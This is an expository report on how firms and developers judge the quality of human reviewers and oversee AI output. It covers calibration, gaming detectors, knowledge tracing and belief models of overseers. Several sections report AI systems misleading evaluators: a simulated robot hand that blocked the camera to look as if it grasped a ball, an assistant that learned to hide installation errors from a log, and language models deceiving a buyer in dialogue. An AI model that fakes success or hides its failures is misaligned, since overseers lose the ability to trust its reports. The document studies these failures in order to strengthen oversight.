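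A firm can roughly estimate how complete its list is from errors found in other ways, such as through client complaints. If 10 of 40 such errors fit no type on the list, the list covers about three quarters of the errors that somebody eventually notices. It could cover a much smaller share of the errors that nobody notices.

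## Confidence and speed as signs of understanding

Planted errors are expensive, and each reviewer sees only a few. At almost no cost, their software can record much more about how they work, such as how long they take, which links they open, when they ask for help and how often they change a verdict. A firm can also ask reviewers how sure they are. Tutoring researchers have long used such records to tell students who lack a skill from those who aren't trying.

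### Calibration and accuracy

*Calibration* is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. A perfectly calibrated reviewer who is 80% sure of each of 100 verdicts gets about 80 of them right. For every level of confidence c,

P(right | confidence = c) = c

The expected calibration error, a common measure of miscalibration, sorts verdicts into groups with similar confidence. It is the average gap between each group's mean confidence and its share of correct verdicts, weighted by group size.

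A calibrated person can still be inaccurate, as three invented reviewers show.

| Reviewer | Stated confidence | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 60% every time | 60% |
| Overconfident | 99% every time | 90% |
| Discerning | 95% on half the verdicts, 55% on the rest | 95% and 55% (75% overall) |

The overconfident reviewer is the most accurate of the three but the only one who is miscalibrated, and the modest reviewer is perfectly calibrated but the least accurate. The discerning reviewer's confidence is the most useful to a manager because it is lower where errors are more likely. Rechecking the half of the verdicts this reviewer is unsure about covers 90% of the errors, compared with 50% for rechecking half of the modest reviewer's verdicts.

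If nobody asks reviewers how sure they are, a manager may infer it from their behaviour, for example by treating a quick verdict they never revise as a confident one. But reviewers who didn't read the output also give quick verdicts.

### Students who game the system

Students *game the system* when they get through exercises by exploiting the software instead of thinking about the material. They may guess quickly until an answer works, or ask for hints until the tutor gives the solution. *Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors* (2026) lists two other patterns that researchers look for in tutors' logs: long inactivity and "wheel-spinning", in which a student keeps practising a skill without mastering it.

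In *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues trained a detector of gaming on classroom observations of students using a mathematics tutor. It used 26 features of each action, such as how long the action took and how many errors the student had made on that skill. Given one student who gamed and learned little and one who did not game, the detector picked out the gaming student 85% of the time. Detectors trained on one year's students and tested on another year's were right 76% or 77% of the time. When the researchers moved a detector between two lessons of the same course, it was right only 53% to 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, even though observers had noticed no real difference in how students gamed the two lessons. A detector of careless reviewing that works for reference lists may also fail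 for computer code, even with the same reviewers.

A detector can also flag gaming where there is none. Huang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Using latent variable models to make gaming-the-system detection robust to context variations*, applied a validated detector to 129 students using an algebra tutor. The students it flagged more often learned about as much as the others (a correlation of −0.02). Much of the flagging depended on the task's format. The fitted model implies that the detector would flag a typical student on about 28% of actions in drop-down menus, 11% in text boxes and 3% in tables.

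Huang and colleagues therefore estimated how often the detector flags students in each format, allowing for their knowledge and practice, and scored each student on how much more or less they gamed than expected. This resembles how item response theory separates ability from difficulty. The correlation with learning became −0.18, and in two further groups of students it strengthened from −0.04 to −0.20 and from −0.29 to −0.36, though these correlations are still modest. A firm could make the same adjustment by comparing each reviewer's speed with other people's on the same outputs.

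Even real gaming may involve effort. For *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had ten university students talk through chemistry problems as they solved them. While gaming, the students planned less, but they often spoke at greater length than at other times and were more likely to process information and notice errors. The sample was small and talking aloud may itself change how people work, but a burst of quick guesses does not prove that someone has stopped thinking.

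Gaming also corrupts the data learner models depend on. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling*, added simulated gaming to the records of two tutoring systems and found that knowledge tracing models tended to predict less accurately, especially when the simulated students guessed at random.

### Guess and slip that depend on context

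Classic Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) gives each skill one guess rate and one slip rate. Baker and colleagues let both rates vary from answer to answer in their 2008 paper, which also capped them at 0.5. They first used students' later answers to estimate whether each answer was a guess or a slip. The probability that a wrong answer was a slip is the probability that the student had the skill at that point, given their next two answers on the same skill.

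Suppose a reviewer who probably has a skill (an estimate of 0.6) misses a planted error, and the probabilities of guessing, slipping and learning are all 0.1. The probability that the miss was a slip is 93% if the reviewer catches the next two errors of that kind, and 2% if the reviewer misses both. Because this calculation needs later answers, the researchers trained a second model to predict its results from what the software can observe at the time, such as response time and requests for help. The predicted rates replace the fixed ones in BKT.

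This version predicted students' next answers better in the original study but has done badly elsewhere. *Ensembling Predictions of Student Knowledge within Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Baker, Pardos and colleagues, 2011) compared it with other models on data from 76 genetics students. In the table, an A′ of 0.5 means that a model predicts no better than chance, as with AUC.

| Model | Next answers (A′) | Correlation with posttest |
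|---|---|---|
| Standard BKT | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Share of right answers so far | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Performance Factors Analysis | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| BKT with contextual guess and slip | 0.49 | −0.24 |

Students whom the contextual model rated higher tended to do worse on the posttest. The researchers suggest that the data set was too small for this method, and most firms would have the same problem. The share of correct answers alone predicted posttest scores almost as well as standard BKT.

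Slips may still be informative. Baker and colleagues (2010), in *Contextual Slip and Prediction of Student Performance*, found that students' slipping in the tutor helped predict their posttest scores even after accounting for BKT's estimate of their knowledge. Zhang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Carelessness Detection using Performance Factor Analysis*, found that what slips indicate about a student depends on how researchers define them. They studied 181 students who played a game about decimals, and estimated how careless each wrong answer was in two ways. One was the calculation from later answers. The other predicted right answers from a knowledge estimate and 17 features such as response time, and treated the part of an error that those features explained as carelessness.

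The two measures of carelessness should have agreed, but their correlation was −0.21. Among students with similar final knowledge estimates, those who were more careless by the first measure scored higher on the posttest, while those who were more careless by the second scored lower. The first measure counts an error as careless only if the student probably had the skill, so able students get high carelessness scores almost by definition. A manager looking for careless reviewers could reach opposite conclusions depending on which measure they used.

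The way material is displayed can also affect the estimated guess rate. *StanBKT* reports an experiment that varied the material's spacing and colour. Incongruent spacing lowered the estimated guess rate by about 6 percentage points and incongruent colour by about 8, with no clear effect on learning. If a firm redesigns its review software, it should re-estimate its reviewers' guess and slip rates before concluding that the reviewers have changed.

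### Bookkeepers who check an AI's work

Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, studied how professional bookkeepers oversee an accounting platform's AI, and the outcomes. The AI assigns each transaction to a category, and a bookkeeper confirms or corrects the category. In six months, 483 bookkeepers made 541,621 checks for 1,184 businesses, confirming the AI's choice 71% of the time. Sinha and Pandey analysed 3,579 bookkeeper-client pairs, each with at least 20 checks.

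They gave each pair a behavioural score that was meant to reflect expertise:

score = 0.4 × timing + 0.3 × (1 − share of own verdicts later undone) + 0.3 × consistency

The timing score is highest when checks average 30 to 300 seconds, and the consistency score rises with the average number of identical verdicts in a row, up to five. Sinha and Pandey measured quality by *survival*, the share of a pair's corrections that no other reviewer later overturned.

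Pairs with high behavioural scores had 68.8% of their corrections survive, against 98.7% for pairs with low scores, which is the opposite of what was expected. Sinha and Pandey then divided the pairs that rarely reversed their own verdicts into two cohorts.

| Cohort | Pairs | Behavioural score | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Expert" (survival of at least 85%) | 1,211 | 70.1 | 99.2% |
| "Overconfident" (survival below 85%) | 577 | 76.2 | 5.2% |

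They conclude that decisive behaviour looks the same in an expert and in a confident novice, so a firm must look at outcomes before it treats decisiveness as skill. That is sensible, but the figures support it less strongly than they seem to. The two cohorts were defined by survival, so some gap between their figures (99.2% and 5.2%) was inevitable.

The 5.2% is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. About 98.4% of all corrections survived. If 29% of the checks were corrections, there were about 157,000 corrections, and other reviewers overturned about 2,500 of them. Even if all of those came from the 577 failing pairs, each pair would have had only four or five corrections overturned on average, while the average pair made roughly 40 corrections. Most of the failing pairs must therefore have made very few corrections, or none.

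The 68.8% figure probably counts every pair equally, however few corrections the pair made, because weighting the two cohorts by their numbers of pairs gives an average of 68.9%. It does not mean that other reviewers overturned almost a third of the corrections by high-scoring bookkeepers. Sinha and Pandey do not explain how they scored pairs with no corrections. If those pairs counted as 0%, many of the "overconfident" reviewers may simply have confirmed everything. That would also raise their behavioural scores, because the formula gives higher scores to long runs of the same verdict. Some may have been rubber-stamping, and others may have had clients whose transactions the AI categorised well.

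Survival is a weak measure of correctness. A wrong correction can survive because nobody looks at it again or because the next reviewer makes the same mistake. The measure also excludes the 71% of checks in which the bookkeeper confirmed the AI's choice, so someone who approves a hundred wrong categories and makes one sound correction that survives has a survival rate of 100%.

Sinha and Pandey call the trait they study calibration, but they define it as correcting the AI when, and only when, it is wrong, which is closer to accuracy. They never asked the bookkeepers how confident they were. The modest reviewer described earlier would not meet this definition despite being perfectly calibrated. Both researchers work for the company they studied, although they published the failure of their own behavioural score.

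#### Tenure, routing and majority votes

Between 98.5% and 99.4% of corrections survived, however long a bookkeeper had worked with a client. Sinha and Pandey infer that reviewer quality is a stable trait that experience does not improve. The failing pairs made too few corrections to affect these averages much, so the averages cannot show whether those pairs were failing from the start. Tenure is also counted separately for each client, so a bookkeeper with 20 years' experience can count as a beginner. Small differences near 100% can matter too. The share of corrections overturned fell by over 40%, from 1.4% in the first week to 0.8% in weeks four to eight, though there was no steady trend.

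Their evidence on predicting the AI's errors is stronger. They trained a model to estimate whether a bookkeeper would confirm each of the AI's choices. Its inputs were the AI's confidence, past confirmation rates for the vendor, category and business, and how unusual the amount was. On businesses outside the training data, its AUC was 0.845, compared with 0.662 for the AI's confidence alone. Among the 20% of transactions with the lowest estimates, bookkeepers had corrected 92.5%.

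The other 80%, which the system would accept automatically, would still have contained 29.1% of all the corrections. By these figures, bookkeepers had corrected nearly one in ten of these transactions. The comparison also assumes the bookkeepers were right, so an error they habitually confirm would look like a safe transaction. Routing would also send reviewers few correct transactions, so a firm would have to add some to detect reviewers who correct everything.

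Sinha and Pandey also tried to measure how much each reviewer contributes to the AI, which learns from the corrections. For each recurring type of transaction at a business, the AI in effect adopts the majority verdict of the reviewers who have handled it. Suppose five reviewers each give the right category 90% of the time, independently. One reviewer's vote changes the result only if the other four split evenly, which happens about 5% of the time, so each good reviewer appears dispensable because the others are usually right too.

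In a sample of 120 pairs, the estimated contribution was unrelated to any measure of quality and only weakly related to the number of verdicts (a correlation of 0.24). Sinha and Pandey conclude that data from such a system cannot identify one reviewer's causal value, although it can show the effect of removing a whole group. Retraining the AI without the reviewers who almost never corrected it changed the confirmation rate by only 0.31 percentage points. Majority voting hides a reviewer's effect on the final result, a problem that does not arise where a single reviewer approves each report. Even with voting, a firm can measure each reviewer's competence by planting errors.

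### Overrating one's own understanding

Asking reviewers how sure they are avoids having to guess it from their speed, but people who know little about a task may also be unable to recognise their mistakes. Sinha and Pandey compare their failing cohort of bookkeepers with the Dunning-Kruger effect, named after a 1999 paper by Justin Kruger and David Dunning in which low performers were highly confident. The comparison is loose because nobody recorded the bookkeepers' confidence.

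Chance can produce part of such a pattern. Suppose every reviewer catches 70% of planted errors and correctly estimates that rate. On a test with ten planted errors, about 15% of reviewers will catch five or fewer and look overconfident by at least 20 points. Another 15% will catch nine or ten and look underconfident. A firm can avoid mistaking this chance variation for real misjudgment by sorting reviewers by their results on one set of items and comparing their confidence with their results on another.

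People can also feel more competent without clear evidence that they are, as the annotators of AI-written dialogues did after practice. Teachers likewise trusted readable graphs that did not improve their decisions. An AI system's fluent explanation of its own work might similarly give a reviewer unearned confidence.

To test whether an AI's explanations create an illusion of understanding, a firm can plant errors in two similar sets of work and give reviewers the explanations for only one. Before showing reviewers their results, it can ask how many errors they think they caught in each set. The explanations create an illusion if they raise reviewers' estimates more than their catch rates.

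Sinha and Pandey cite studies from 1980 and 2019 which found that repeated, explicit feedback on results can improve calibration. Reviewers seldom get such feedback in ordinary work, but planted errors can provide it. Better calibration does not necessarily mean better reviewing, since the overconfident reviewer in the first table could learn to report 90% confidence and still miss the same errors.

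### Using behaviour once outcomes are known

When a reviewer misses a planted error, the firm can use the log to help work out why. A reviewer who approves a fabricated reference in four seconds without opening the link did not check it. One who opens the link, spends two minutes on the page and then approves the reference more likely lacks the rule about comparing titles. Both get the same score on that item, but probably only the second needs to be taught the rule.

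The log can also help a manager choose which approvals to recheck. Suppose reviewers miss 15% of planted fabrications when they open the link and 80% when they do not. If fabrications are equally common in both cases, an approved reference is about five times as likely to be fabricated when the reviewer did not open the link. The real ratio may be smaller, because reviewers probably open more links when a reference looks suspicious.

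It is uncertain how much behaviour adds in practice. When Sinha and Pandey counted their behavioural score only for reviewers whose corrections survived, its correlation with catching errors in hard cases was just 0.07. But that score combined general habits. A record of one specific check, such as opening a link, might predict better.

Any such measure will also change what reviewers do. If a manager rechecks approvals where links were left unopened, reviewers can learn to open every link without reading it. Baker and colleagues saw students teach one another new ways to game the tutor, and warned that a detector soon stops working if students have a reason to game it too. A firm would reduce this problem if it used the logs to decide where to plant its next errors and judged reviewers only by the errors they caught.

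## What the overseer believes the AI did

An overseer with every relevant skill who pays full attention can still approve bad work if the evidence is misleading about what the AI did. A *belief model* is a formal description of what an overseer thinks the AI did, given what the overseer saw. Some researchers want to use such models to interpret feedback. If an overseer praises the AI for something it did not do, the praise still shows what the overseer wants, and a developer who knew about the mistake could train the AI to actually do it.

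### The robot hand

In the best-known case, from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared video clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp a ball. The robot instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

The evaluators presumably knew what a grasp was, but the video made depth hard to judge. OpenAI solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene as a depth cue.

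Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a remedy that leaves the overseer's view unchanged. If the developer knows the overseer thought the robot was holding the ball, the positive feedback is evidence that holding the ball is good. The developer can then reward real grasps, even though the overseer never realized the robot's grasp was fake.

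### Attaching feedback to the believed behaviour

Lang and Forré build their model in five steps:

1. The overseer thinks in *features*, which are high-level properties of the AI's behaviour, such as whether the robot grasped the ball.
2. Each complete run of behaviour, called a trajectory, has a true strength for every feature, meaning the extent to which the feature is present.
3. The overseer places a value on each feature. The true worth of a trajectory is the sum of its true strengths, each multiplied by the value of that feature.
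4. The overseer sees an observation, such as a video, and forms a belief about the strength of each feature.
5. The overseer's feedback is the same weighted sum, but with believed strengths in place of true ones.

In symbols, with v for the value of a feature,

true worth = Σ (true strength × v)

feedback = Σ (believed strength × v)

Believed and true strengths can differ even if the overseer sees everything. For example, someone who reads every line of a mathematical proof may still be unable to tell whether it is correct.

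Suppose an overseer values a grasp at 4 points and each jerky movement at −1. The developer doesn't know these values but has the overseer's scores for two clips.

| | Real grasp | Apparent grasp |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 grasp, 2 jerks | 0 grasps, 1 jerk |
| What the overseer believes | 1 grasp, 2 jerks | 1 grasp, 1 jerk |
| Overseer's score | 4 − 2 = 2 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| True worth | 4 − 2 = 2 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

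Let g be the value of a grasp and j the value of a jerk. Naive learning matches the scores with what happened:

g + 2j = 2 and j = 3

The solution is g = −4 and j = 3, so both values have the wrong sign. A robot trained on them would score 15 points by jerking five times without touching the ball. Belief-aware learning matches the scores with what the overseer believed:

g + 2j = 2 and g + j = 3

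This gives g = 4 and j = −1, the overseer's actual values. The apparent grasp is then worth −1 and the real grasp is worth 2, so the robot does better by actually grasping the ball.

The developer needs to know both what the robot did and what the overseer thought it did. In a simulation, the software records the robot's movements. But when an AI more capable than its overseers writes a long program, nobody may be able to say which features the program really has.

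### Ambiguity, completeness and covering

Two clips were enough because the overseer believed they showed different mixtures of grasps and jerks. If the overseer had believed that both clips showed one grasp and one jerk, both would have scored 3, and the developer would know only that g + j = 3. A grasp could be worth 4 and a jerk −1, or the other way round. Lang and Forré use the term *ambiguity* for what the feedback leaves undetermined. More feedback on clips that look the same to the overseer does not reduce it.

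In one of their examples, an evaluator scores four pieces of AI-written code and cares about security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece contains a vulnerability, but the evaluator overlooks it. Because the evaluator never believes that any of the code is vulnerable, the scores contain no information about how bad the evaluator considers vulnerabilities. Even a developer with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs could therefore infer values that reward vulnerabilities.

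The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator also scores a fifth piece of code with a vulnerability that they do recognise. The evaluator still misses the other vulnerability, but the developer now knows how much the evaluator dislikes vulnerabilities and can apply that value to both.

A belief model is *complete* if no ambiguity remains. This is guaranteed if every mixture of features that can really occur can be made by adding and subtracting multiples of mixtures the overseer has believed they saw. Overseers therefore don't have to be right about every output, but they must at least sometimes recognise each kind of problem that matters. For example, someone who recognises a tenth of all vulnerabilities can still give usable feedback on them.

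Prior knowledge can fill some gaps. In another example, a child called Alice scores stories that vary in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her scores for four suitably varied stories determine how much she values each feature. Three stories are enough if the developer already knows that a child who likes scary stories dislikes moral lessons to the same degree, and vice versa.

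All this assumes that the developer knows which features the overseer thinks in, which is unrealistic, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. One belief model *covers* another if it can represent every combination of true worth and feedback that the other can. Suppose the overseer cares about the total number of jerks, while the developer's model counts jerks to the left and to the right separately. The developer's model covers the overseer's, because the total is the sum of the two counts. If a covering model is also complete, the developer can use it to recover the right values without knowing the overseer's features.

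The drawback of covering is that a more detailed model can leave more ambiguity. If every jerk in the clips was to the left, the value of a jerk to the right remains unknown. The developer could resolve this by assuming that direction doesn't matter. Lang and Forré show the same effect in a tiny grid world where a hand has to press a button and the evaluator sees the scene only from below. A model that distinguishes every arrangement of hand and button is complete if it gives mirrored and rotated arrangements the same value, but incomplete without that assumption.

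### Building a covering model from AI

Since nobody can write down all the features that people use, Lang and Forré suggest taking them from a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data. Such a model turns its input into a long list of internal numbers, called activations. The procedure would be:

1. Give a capable model the full trajectory and treat its activations as the true strengths.
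2. Give an adapted version of the model only what the overseer saw and treat its activations as the believed strengths.
3. Find a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum of the believed strengths predicts the overseer's feedback.
4. Apply the same weights to the activations for full trajectories, and use the resulting scores to train the AI.

Research on sparse autoencoders makes covering plausible, because they use a linear map to convert activations into concepts people can interpret. If the overseer's features are weighted sums of activations, nobody has to identify them. The capable model's reports of what happened also don't have to be honest, as long as its activations contain the information.

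The model would have to be very capable, since it would need to represent features that people cannot judge. Lang and Forré gave the example of whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, which was an open question when they wrote.

The second step is the weakest, and Lang and Forré call it the most speculative part of the proposal. The adapted version has to overlook whatever the overseer overlooks. They offer three ways to achieve this:

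- If the overseer's only disadvantage is missing information, the same model will do, provided that it gets only the overseer's view.
- Developers could prompt the model to think "like a typical human evaluator", or train it further to do so.
- They could use an earlier, less capable version of the model, which might have similar blind spots.

A prompt may change what the model writes without changing its activations. Lang and Forré cite findings that activations can sometimes be used to tell whether a statement is true even when the model's answer is false. But they also cite a model that was trained to predict people's behaviour in experiments and whose activations could be used to predict human brain activity. The earlier version is also doubtful, because a half-trained model could easily miss different things than a tired accountant would.

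The paper contains proofs and invented examples, but no experiments with people or AI models. It assumes that values add up across features, and its main results assume that overseers can put an exact number on what they think they saw. Lang and Forré recommend first testing the idea on simulated overseers whose features and beliefs the researchers know.

### Feedback from partial observations

The framework generalises *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which models a belief as a probability for every possible sequence of events. To compare two observations, the overseer estimates the value of each by averaging over the sequences that might have produced it, weighted by their probability. These averages replace the rewards in the usual formula for choices between two answers.

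In Lang and colleagues' main example, an AI assistant installs two pieces of software, and the overseer sees only a log. The assistant can skip the second installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it with a command that hides error messages. If the second installation is missing from the log, the overseer can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure. An overseer who thinks hiding is unlikely will rate such logs too highly, and training will teach the assistant to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the AI's behaviour looks better than the best possible behaviour and the overseer overestimates it more. The definition doesn't require intent. In the robot example, the overseer overestimates the apparent grasp by 4 points.

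Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message in the log by default. If the overseer takes the missing message as a sign that the assistant did nothing, training will teach the assistant to produce long logs that the overseer doesn't want to read. This is *overjustification*, in which the AI reduces the overseer's underestimation of its work at the expense of the work's true value. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

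Assuming that the same events always produce the same observation, Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these problems must occur whenever ordinary training on partial observations leads to suboptimal behaviour. They then tested belief-aware learning with a simulated overseer in four versions of the installation examples. Ordinary learning chose the wrong behaviour in all four, while belief-aware learning chose the right behaviour in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback did not settle which behaviour was right. Ambiguity also remained in the failed case. Since the learner received the simulated overseer's exact beliefs, the experiment shows that the mathematics works but not that anyone could obtain such beliefs from a person.

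A further proof shows that, when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred worth. Larger errors can badly distort it, as in the robot example. Suppose the developer assumes the overseer was only 90% convinced by the apparent grasp, and so uses a believed strength of 0.9 instead of 1. The inferred values become 5 for a grasp and −1.5 for a jerk, which are still usable. With an assumed strength of 0.4, they become −20 and 11, which are worse than the values from naive learning. More clips would make the estimates more stable, but a developer who only roughly knows what overseers believe could do harm by correcting for those beliefs.

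### Beliefs about what the AI can do

Overseers also have beliefs about how capable an AI is, and these can affect their feedback even if they see exactly what it did. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver. If a rater prefers the short road because they overestimate the car, a car trained on that preference may drive off the cliff.

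In their model, the rater judges each action by how well things would go if the AI then behaved as the rater expects. The ideal expectation is the one whose resulting preferences produce the best trained AI. If a rater's estimate of an action's long-run return differs from the ideal by δ, the trained AI's expected return falls by at most

δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight of the next step's reward relative to the current one. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 point can cost up to 10. The proof covers a simple case in which raters choose without random error between single actions, and the AI can follow all their preferences.

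Dandekar and colleagues tested the theory in a simulated grid with a goal and two cliffs. The agent sometimes moved at random, and simulated raters assumed some rate of random moves when giving preferences. The table shows the average return after training.

| Random moves the rater assumes | Agent makes 0% | Agent makes 10% | Agent makes 30% | Agent makes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
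| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A correct assumption gave the best result for three of the four agents, though by a small margin for the agent with 30% random moves. For the agent with 10% random moves, raters who assumed it was perfect did better than raters who assumed correctly.

They also ran an experiment in which people compared 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the final analysis used 46 per group.

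People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we pick one person at random from each group, the chance that the one who saw the crashes prefers more cautious driving is 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

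The result supports the claim that beliefs about an AI affect preferences, but the evidence is modest. Quality checks removed 44% of participants, and the analysis kept only answers given with extremely high confidence. The crash video may also have made people more worried about accidents in general. Dandekar and colleagues argue against this, noting that people who saw the video also wrote more critically about the car's skills, as rated by GPT-4. The experiment did not train a car on the preferences, so it doesn't show that correcting raters' beliefs improves the trained car.

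These beliefs create a similar risk of misattribution. If a developer interprets a preference for caution as a lasting preference for slow driving, a more capable car trained on the same data may drive more slowly than anyone wants.

### Later tests and alternatives

There seems to be no published test of Lang and Forré's full proposal. The closest later work uses belief models to measure deception. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had language models talk to each other in situations such as a house sale, where the seller knows the house's true features. After each of the seller's statements, another language model estimated the buyer's beliefs about each feature. The distance between these beliefs and the truth, called belief misalignment, matched people's judgements of deception better than any other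 measure they tested. Training against it reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models.

This shows that a language model's estimates of what someone believes about each feature can be a useful training signal. However, the listener was also a language model, and the researchers already knew the relevant features and their true values. They used the estimates to penalise speakers for misleading the listener, whereas Lang and Forré want to find out what a misled overseer values.

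Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that belief models require someone to specify the belief states by hand, which doesn't work for the open-ended tasks AI agents perform. This objection clearly applies to the installation examples and the house sale. Lang and Forré's use of activations is meant to avoid the problem, but the objection stands until someone tries their method.

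It may often be easier to correct the overseer's belief, as OpenAI did with the white lines, than to model it. *RLHS* (2025) addresses a related problem, that people mispredict the consequences of an AI's advice, by showing evaluators simulated outcomes before they give feedback. Lang and colleagues also mention combining a few expensive evaluations based on full information with many cheap ones, and letting overseers question the AI about what they could not see. Belief models are most useful for feedback that developers have already collected and for work too long or too difficult to show in full.

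### Combining skill estimates with belief estimates

Knowledge tracing estimates something about a person that carries over from one item to the next, such as whether a reviewer can recognise a security flaw, whereas a belief model estimates what the person thinks happened in one case. A reviewer with an excellent record may still be wrong about the program on the screen. No published study appears to have combined the two methods, so the rest of this comparison is inference.

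A skill estimate could supply some of the believed strengths that Lang and Forré's model needs. Suppose two reviewers both consider a security flaw worth −5 points. Knowledge tracing estimates a 90% probability that the first reviewer has the skill to recognise it (the knowledge component) and a 20% probability that the second does. If reviewers with the skill miss the flaw 10% of the time (the slip rate) and those without it never identify the flaw by luck, the first reviewer notices it 81% of the time and the second 18%. On average, the flaw then lowers the first reviewer's scores by 4.05 points and the second's by 0.9.

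Under naive learning, the second reviewer would appear to hardly mind the flaw. Dividing each reviewer's average drop by their rate of noticing gives −5 for both. When the rate is low, a small error in it can change the result substantially. If the second reviewer actually notices the flaw 10% of the time, the average drop is 0.5 points, and dividing by the assumed 18% gives about −2.8. If someone never notices the flaw, the drop and the rate are both zero, so the correction cannot show how much they would mind it, which is the ambiguity in the code example.

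These rates are averages, and the reviewer's behaviour can improve the estimate for a single item. Suppose reviewers who notice the flaw mention it 95% of the time. If the skilled reviewer approves a flawed program without mentioning the flaw, the chance that they noticed it falls from 81% to 18%. Asking reviewers to write down what they think the AI did would provide more direct evidence, but would take some of their time.

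Lack of skill explains only some false beliefs. Someone who can recognise a bad installation will still miss one if the error isn't visible in the log. How often reviewers notice errors therefore also depends on whether the evidence was available to them, and a firm has to estimate its availability from the material they received.

Ignoring what a reviewer could see would also distort the skill estimate. With guess and slip rates of 0.1, a single miss lowers a reviewer's estimated probability of having the skill from 90% to 50%. But if the log hid the error, reviewers with and without the skill were equally likely to miss it, so the estimate should not change. A firm that traces its reviewers' skills should therefore record what each reviewer could see, and exclude from the estimate any errors that nobody could have found in the material provided.

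## Weighting raters, assigning items and flagging likely errors

Estimating what its raters know helps a firm only if the estimates change a decision. It could use them to decide how much each rater's verdict counts, who judges which output, and which verdicts a second person should check.

### The log-odds weight

Suppose several raters each judge whether an output is flawed or sound. Half of all outputs are flawed, each rater is right with a known probability p on both kinds, and the raters make their mistakes independently. By Bayes' theorem, each rejection multiplies the odds that the output is flawed by p / (1 − p), and each approval divides the odds by the same factor. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so each vote has the weight

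w = ln[p / (1 − p)]

and the panel should choose the verdict with the larger total weight. Nitzan and Paroush proved in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982) that under these conditions no other way of combining the votes is right more often.

Take a panel whose members are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. A simple majority is right if at least two of them are:

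0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 2 × (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.79

The best rater's weight is 2.20 and the other two have weights of 0.41 each, so the weighted vote always follows the best rater and is right 90% of the time. The firm would get the same accuracy by employing only that rater. Six weaker raters would all have to disagree with the best one to change the verdict, and a panel of the best rater and six weaker ones would be right 90.1% of the time.

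The formula adapts easily to unequal base rates and to raters who make one kind of error more often than the other. If only 5% of outputs are flawed, the firm adds ln(0.05 / 0.95), or −2.94, to the total for "flawed". A rater who rejects a share H of flawed outputs and a share F of sound ones gets two weights, ln(H / F) for a rejection and ln[(1 − F) / (1 − H)] for an approval. The Dawid-Skene method in effect uses these weights when it re-estimates whether each output is flawed.

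The independence assumption is harder to drop. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, call it the only truly restrictive assumption. Suppose three raters are each right 70% of the time but learned from the same guide and always give the same verdict, while a fourth, who works independently, is right 85% of the time. The three have a combined weight of 2.54 against the fourth's 1.73, so they always win and the panel is right 70% of the time, less often than the fourth rater alone. A firm that calculated the weights from individual records, assuming independence, would expect the panel to be right 88% of the time.

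A firm also has to estimate p. A rater who has judged ten out of ten gold items correctly gets an estimated p of 1 and an infinite weight, so nobody could outvote them. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a cruder weight, p − ½, which never exceeds 0.5, but a firm using it cannot make full use of one outstanding rater. They also give a Bayesian solution, which in its simplest form adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each record. Ten out of ten then gives a p of 11/12 and a weight of 2.40.

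Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* that estimation errors do little harm on average if they are as likely to be too high as too low. In a particular panel, however, they can still remove the whole benefit of weighting. If the firm estimates the accuracies in the first example as 80%, 60% and 80% (the last being the best rater's), any two raters can outvote the third, and the panel's accuracy falls back to 79%. Overrating a rater usually does more harm than underrating one.

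Scoring also gives raters reason to change their behaviour. A rater who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, which reverses their votes. Bai and colleagues advise ignoring such raters, because a malicious one who knew about the reversal could push the panel towards the wrong verdict by voting correctly. Conformity is probably a more common problem. If a firm estimates accuracy from agreement with other raters and pays accordingly, raters do best by guessing what the others will say. Their errors then become correlated, and the firm overestimates everyone's accuracy. Hidden gold items give raters less reason to conform, as long as they cannot recognise the items.

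### Separate weights for separate skills

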